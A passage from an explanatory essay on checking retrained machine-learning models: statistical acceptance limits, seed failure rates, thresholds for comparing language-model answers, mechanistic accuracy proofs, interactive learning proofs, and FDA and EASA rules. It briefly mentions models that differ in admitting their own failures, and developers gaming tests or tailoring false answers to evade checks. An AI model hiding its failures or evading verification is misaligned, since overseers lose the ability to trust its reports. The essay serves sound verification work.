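Whoever writes the specification chooses the limits a, b, c and d. All four conditions concern the model's function, so reordering or rescaling its units can't move it out of the range.

For example, if a = 8% and b = 10%, a speech recogniser that gets 8% of words wrong overall but 12% wrong for one group of speakers is outside the range.

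A test can only estimate these shares, so a model has to beat each limit by a margin. Suppose the limit on errors is 5% and the test has 1,000 cases. If the inspector wants at most a 5% chance of passing a model that exceeds the limit, they can allow no more than 38 errors, or 3.8%. A model with a true error rate of 4.5% is acceptable but would pass only about 16% of the time. With 10,000 cases, the inspector can allow errors of about 4.6%, and the same model would pass about 74% of the time. A larger test therefore rejects fewer acceptable models without passing more bad ones.

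To set limits for groups, the inspector needs enough test cases in each group. If a group has only 100 cases, the inspector can allow at most one error and still have the same confidence that the group's error rate is below 5%.

Prohibited behaviour is harder still, because the limit is usually close to zero. If a model behaves well on all n randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below

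1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 prompts, this is 0.1%. No number of sampled prompts can show that the rate is exactly zero, and the result does not apply to other kinds of prompts.

### How many retrained models to test

The same formula applies to training runs. If a developer trains n models with different seeds and all of them pass, we can be 95% confident that the procedure's failure rate, the share of runs that produce an unacceptable model, is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the failure rate were higher, the chance of n passes in a row would be less than 5%.

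| Models tested, all passing | Upper limit on the procedure's failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The speech-recogniser study used six seeds, which is more than many experiments use. But even if all six models passed, more than a third of future runs could still fail. For a given number of runs, a single failure considerably raises the highest plausible failure rate. If 19 of 20 models pass, the rate could still be as high as 22%.

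The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that they use the same procedure as future runs, and that each test result is correct. A new dataset changes the procedure, so earlier passes may no longer be evidence about future runs. A developer could learn more from the models' scores than from passes and failures alone, but a few scores give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs.

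Running 3,000 prompts through the one model a developer wants to release is much cheaper and easier than training 59 large models. If that model passes, it doesn't matter much to its users whether the next training run would have failed.

The procedure's failure rate matters when nobody tests each model. If a company trains a separate network for each of 1,000 clinics and relies on the procedure alone, a 5% failure rate means that about 50 clinics will get an unacceptable network. The company would need to either test each network or show that the failure rate is much lower, and showing that takes hundreds of runs of the procedure.

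Testing only the candidate for release has its own risk, because a developer can train many models and submit whichever one passes. If a training procedure always produces unacceptable models, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. Testing the chosen model again on fresh cases reduces the chance of a false acceptance to about 3%. The inspector should therefore reserve some test cases that the developer has never used to choose a model.

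### How wide to make the range

A check on a training run needs a tolerance based on how much honest runs vary, because its only purpose is to distinguish honest runs from dishonest ones. The limits of an acceptance range should instead depend on what users need. For example, to accept all six speech recognisers, the limit on the error rate for volunteers' recordings would have to be loose enough to include the worst recogniser. If users can't tolerate that error rate, the developer should improve the procedure or discard the bad runs rather than loosen the limit.

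However, some specifications require a new model to behave much like an approved one. The inspector then needs a measure of the distance between the two models' behavior and a threshold for accepting the new one. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) studies how to choose the threshold, but it compares repeated answers from one language model rather than retrained models.

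He measured the distance between two answers with another network, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts on the same subject usually get similar lists, so the distance between them is small. He used half of his questions to choose the threshold, 0.608, that best separated repeated answers to one question from answers to different questions. On the other half, this threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

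The threshold failed on false answers about the right subject. Alimoğlu compared each false answer with five new answers to the same question and used the median distance. Of the 29 false answers, 27 passed. One false answer reversed the order of two Civil War battles, but its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115.

More repetitions did not help, since 26 false answers had already passed with a single comparison. Repetition makes the measured distance more precise, but a false answer whose true distance is below the threshold still passes. Honest answers were typically only 0.088 apart, so the threshold was about seven times as large as a typical question required. It had to be that large to accept honest answers to the questions on which the model varied most.

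Alimoğlu then gave each question its own threshold. If μ is the average distance between the new answers and σ is the standard deviation of those distances, an answer passes when

median distance to the new answers ≤ μ + σ

For example, if the new answers to one question are 0.08 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the threshold is 0.11. An answer at a distance of 0.2 fails, although it would easily have passed the fixed threshold. For a question with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer at the same distance passes.

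This rule caught 19 of the 29 false answers and accepted all 15 honest ones. The best fixed threshold that also accepted all 15 honest answers caught nine false ones, even though it was chosen with hindsight. The rule also caught most false answers tailored to get past it. But it needs enough repetitions to estimate the normal variation. With three new answers instead of five, it wrongly rejected three of the 15 honest answers.

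The exact figures come from a small trial by one researcher and may not apply to retrained models. But the reason for the improvement probably does apply, because the variation between retrained models also depends on the conditions. The six speech recognisers were almost equally accurate on audiobooks, so a single nine-point tolerance, wide enough for the volunteers' recordings, would miss a serious deterioration on audiobooks. An inspector comparing models should therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of data.

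### Accuracy proofs for every seed

For small networks, a proof can remove the uncertainty of testing a sample. To be useful for a range of models, the proof should not need to be rewritten from scratch after each training run. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs that work for every seed.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random seed, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The researchers examined one network in detail and found that its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, then copies what it attends to. They confirmed by measurement that all 151 networks use this method.

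Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a calculation C on the network's weights. The argument shows that for any network with this architecture,

C(weights) ≤ true accuracy

The calculation therefore gives an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. After retraining, the argument still holds, and the developer only has to repeat the calculation with the new weights.

The simplest calculation runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Another needs less computation because it uses the weighted average that attention computes. To show that the network is right about 50, 20, 7, 31, we only need to check simpler sequences that have the same largest number, 50, and the same last number, 31, and contain at most one of 20 and 7. If the network is right about all of these, it must also be right about the original sequence. Other calculations need even less computation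 because they use the full explanation of how the network finds the largest number.

| What the calculation uses | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Full explanation of the method | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee drops because the calculations that take less compute assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. A network contains many small irregularities that mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof that doesn't show why they cancel has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues found that in some proofs, these worst cases add up until the guarantee is close to zero.

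If a specification requires 90% accuracy, the calculation with simpler sequences would accept a typical one of these networks. The calculation that needs the least compute would wrongly reject it, even though its real accuracy is over 99%. A valid proof can't lead to accepting a network whose accuracy is below 90%.

A loose guarantee can also be a sign that an explanation doesn't match the network. Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for networks that fitted their simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to assess explanations found by other methods. If a retrained network solved the task differently, the calculation would still give a valid guarantee, but probably a very low one.

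These networks have no MLPs and no layer normalisation, and the task has an exact answer. Nobody has shown that the approach works for a language model. To prove a limit on prohibited behaviour, developers would also need a formal definition of that behaviour, which is much harder to write than a definition of the largest number.

### Proving that a model is close to the best possible

A fixed limit on errors can be too loose. If a model gets 10% of cases wrong, users would like to know whether a better training run could have reached 2%. An inspector can estimate the model's error rate from a sample, but finding the best possible error rate seems to require training many models.

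In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff proposed a way for the developer to help with this. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), they began the study of proof systems in which an inspector exchanges messages with an untrusted developer to check what the developer has learned. The model should be probably approximately correct, or PAC, which here means that

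Pr[the inspector accepts f although E(f) > E_best + ε] ≤ δ

where E_best is the lowest error rate of any model in an agreed class, ε is the permitted gap, and δ is a small probability. The guarantee must hold even if the developer lies.

A simple class of rules shows how a developer can prove that no better model exists. Suppose every rule has the form "treat the patient if the test score is at least t", and the developer's choice of t gives 10% errors. The developer then points out two facts about the patients:

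- 9% of all patients are ill and score below 40;
- 9% of all patients are healthy and score 60 or more.

If t is 40 or higher, the rule misses all the ill patients who score below 40. If t is below 40, it treats all the healthy patients who score 60 or more. Whatever t is, the rule therefore has an error rate of at least 9%, and the developer's rule is within one percentage point of the best. The inspector only has to estimate from a sample of patients what share falls into each of these two groups.

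With a single threshold, the inspector could try every value of t as easily as check the developer's evidence. Interaction becomes useful for richer classes of models, where finding the best model takes much more data or computation than checking the evidence. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* gives interactive protocols of this kind for certain functions with yes-or-no answers. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Mutreja and Shafer extended the idea to more general statistical algorithms in 2022.

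These functions are far simpler than a language model, so the method is not yet a practical way to check one. The method also compares only average errors, so a model can be close to the best in its class and still work badly for a particular group or on rare inputs. The best model in the class may also not be good enough to use.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer get planned changes approved in advance instead. For devices that use AI, FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing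 them, and their likely effects. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

The FDA's edition of December 2024 described the recommended tests in detail. The manufacturer should

- state the acceptance criteria in advance;
- keep the test data away from the people and processes that develop the model;
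- compare each new version with both the original and the latest version;
- record any failure to meet the criteria and not release the version, unless the cause turns out to be unrelated to the plan.

Comparing each new version with the original model helps prevent gradual decline. If each update could pass while missing one percentage point more cancers than the version before it, five updates could raise the share of missed cancers by five points. The FDA also asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about it through repeated attempts, the risk described above.

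The plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining on new data of the same type or adding support for another make of camera can qualify, so the hospital's skin-cancer network might be covered. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

A plan may also allow devices to change automatically, or differently at each clinic or for each patient. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for automatic changes. The procedure's failure rate matters more when there are local versions, because testing one clinic's version gives only limited evidence about another's.

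The FDA approves a range of future versions in advance but still expects them to be tested. Its guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) places more weight on how the developer trains a model. Engineers can usually trace the behaviour of conventional aircraft software to written requirements, but a trained network's behaviour depends on its data. According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA therefore proposed "learning assurance", which moves much of the checking to the data and the learning process. EASA sees the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network will also perform well on data it was not trained on.

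A joint project with the company Daedalean arranged these checks in a W-shaped sequence, according to EASA (2021). Developers manage the data, train the model and verify the learning process. They then implement the model for use and verify this version separately, because converting it, for example by rounding the weights, can change its behaviour even if the training was sound. Finally, they verify the data and learning independently and check the result against the original requirements.

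In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also includes robustness tests, monitoring during use, and configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. It recommends matching the amount of evidence to the risk. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a new draft of its technical guidance in June 2026, so these requirements are still developing.

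Both agencies come close to the combined policy. The FDA's plans make it easier to replace a model, while EASA's approach emphasizes evidence about the model's training more. Neither agency relies on the training procedure alone.

### Faults that nobody measured

The main objection to a range is that if it is wide enough to allow legitimate variation, it may also admit a model with an unmeasured fault. For example, a specification that covered only puzzle-solving could accept all of Feng and colleagues' small Qwen models, however much they differed in admitting their failures.

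Approving one fixed model would not have revealed this difference either, because the inspector would have approved whichever model the developer submitted. But a fixed model's unmeasured faults stay the same, so people can discover them through use. If a model has handled a million independent cases without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar cases is below about three in a million. A retrained model has no such record, and no ordinary test before release is large enough to replace it.

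Narrowing the range helps only if the fault affects something the inspector measures. Alimoğlu's tighter thresholds caught more false answers because most of these were a little further from the honest answers than the honest answers were from each other. But the answer with the reversed battles passed both kinds of threshold. Similarly, the absolute-value network with the hidden fault matches the reference exactly between −10 and 10, so it would pass a test on that range even with a tolerance of zero.

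Adding measurements is therefore often better than narrowing the range of accepted models. A test on larger inputs would expose the hidden fault. Reading the weights of a large model can't replace such tests, because weight audits still miss too much.

Retraining can show what a specification has left out. If a developer trains several models from different seeds and compares them on unusual inputs, their disagreements point to behaviour that the training data and specification do not settle. The inspector can then decide which behaviour is acceptable and add a limit for it. Feng and colleagues' experiment would have led to a limit on unreported failures. However, this comparison can't expose a fault that all the models share, such as the skin-cancer classifier's reliance on ink marks.

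The old model can also help check the new one. Before switching, the hospital could run both networks on the same 10,000 photographs without using the new network's answers for treatment. If they disagree on 300, doctors can examine those 300 instead of all 10,000. The old network's track record would still not apply to the new one, but the hospital would learn where the two differ in practice. If a fault appears after the switch, the hospital can return to the old network and confirm by its hash that the right file was restored.

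A dishonest developer is a harder problem because they can search for a fault that passes every published test, whereas an honest training run produces an unmeasured fault only by accident. Secret test cases make that search harder. Replaying parts of the training run, as SciCheck does, can expose extensive tampering but may miss a change to a single segment. Accepting a narrower range of models would not stop a developer who hides the fault in inputs that the tests don't cover.

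These measures reduce the risk of accepting retrained models but do not remove it, so the choice also depends on what happens without retraining. If cameras, patients or attacks change, an old model can become worse even though its file stays the same, which gives the hospital good reason to accept a new model that passes its tests. If conditions are stable and a rare failure could be catastrophic, keeping the model with the long record is the better choice.
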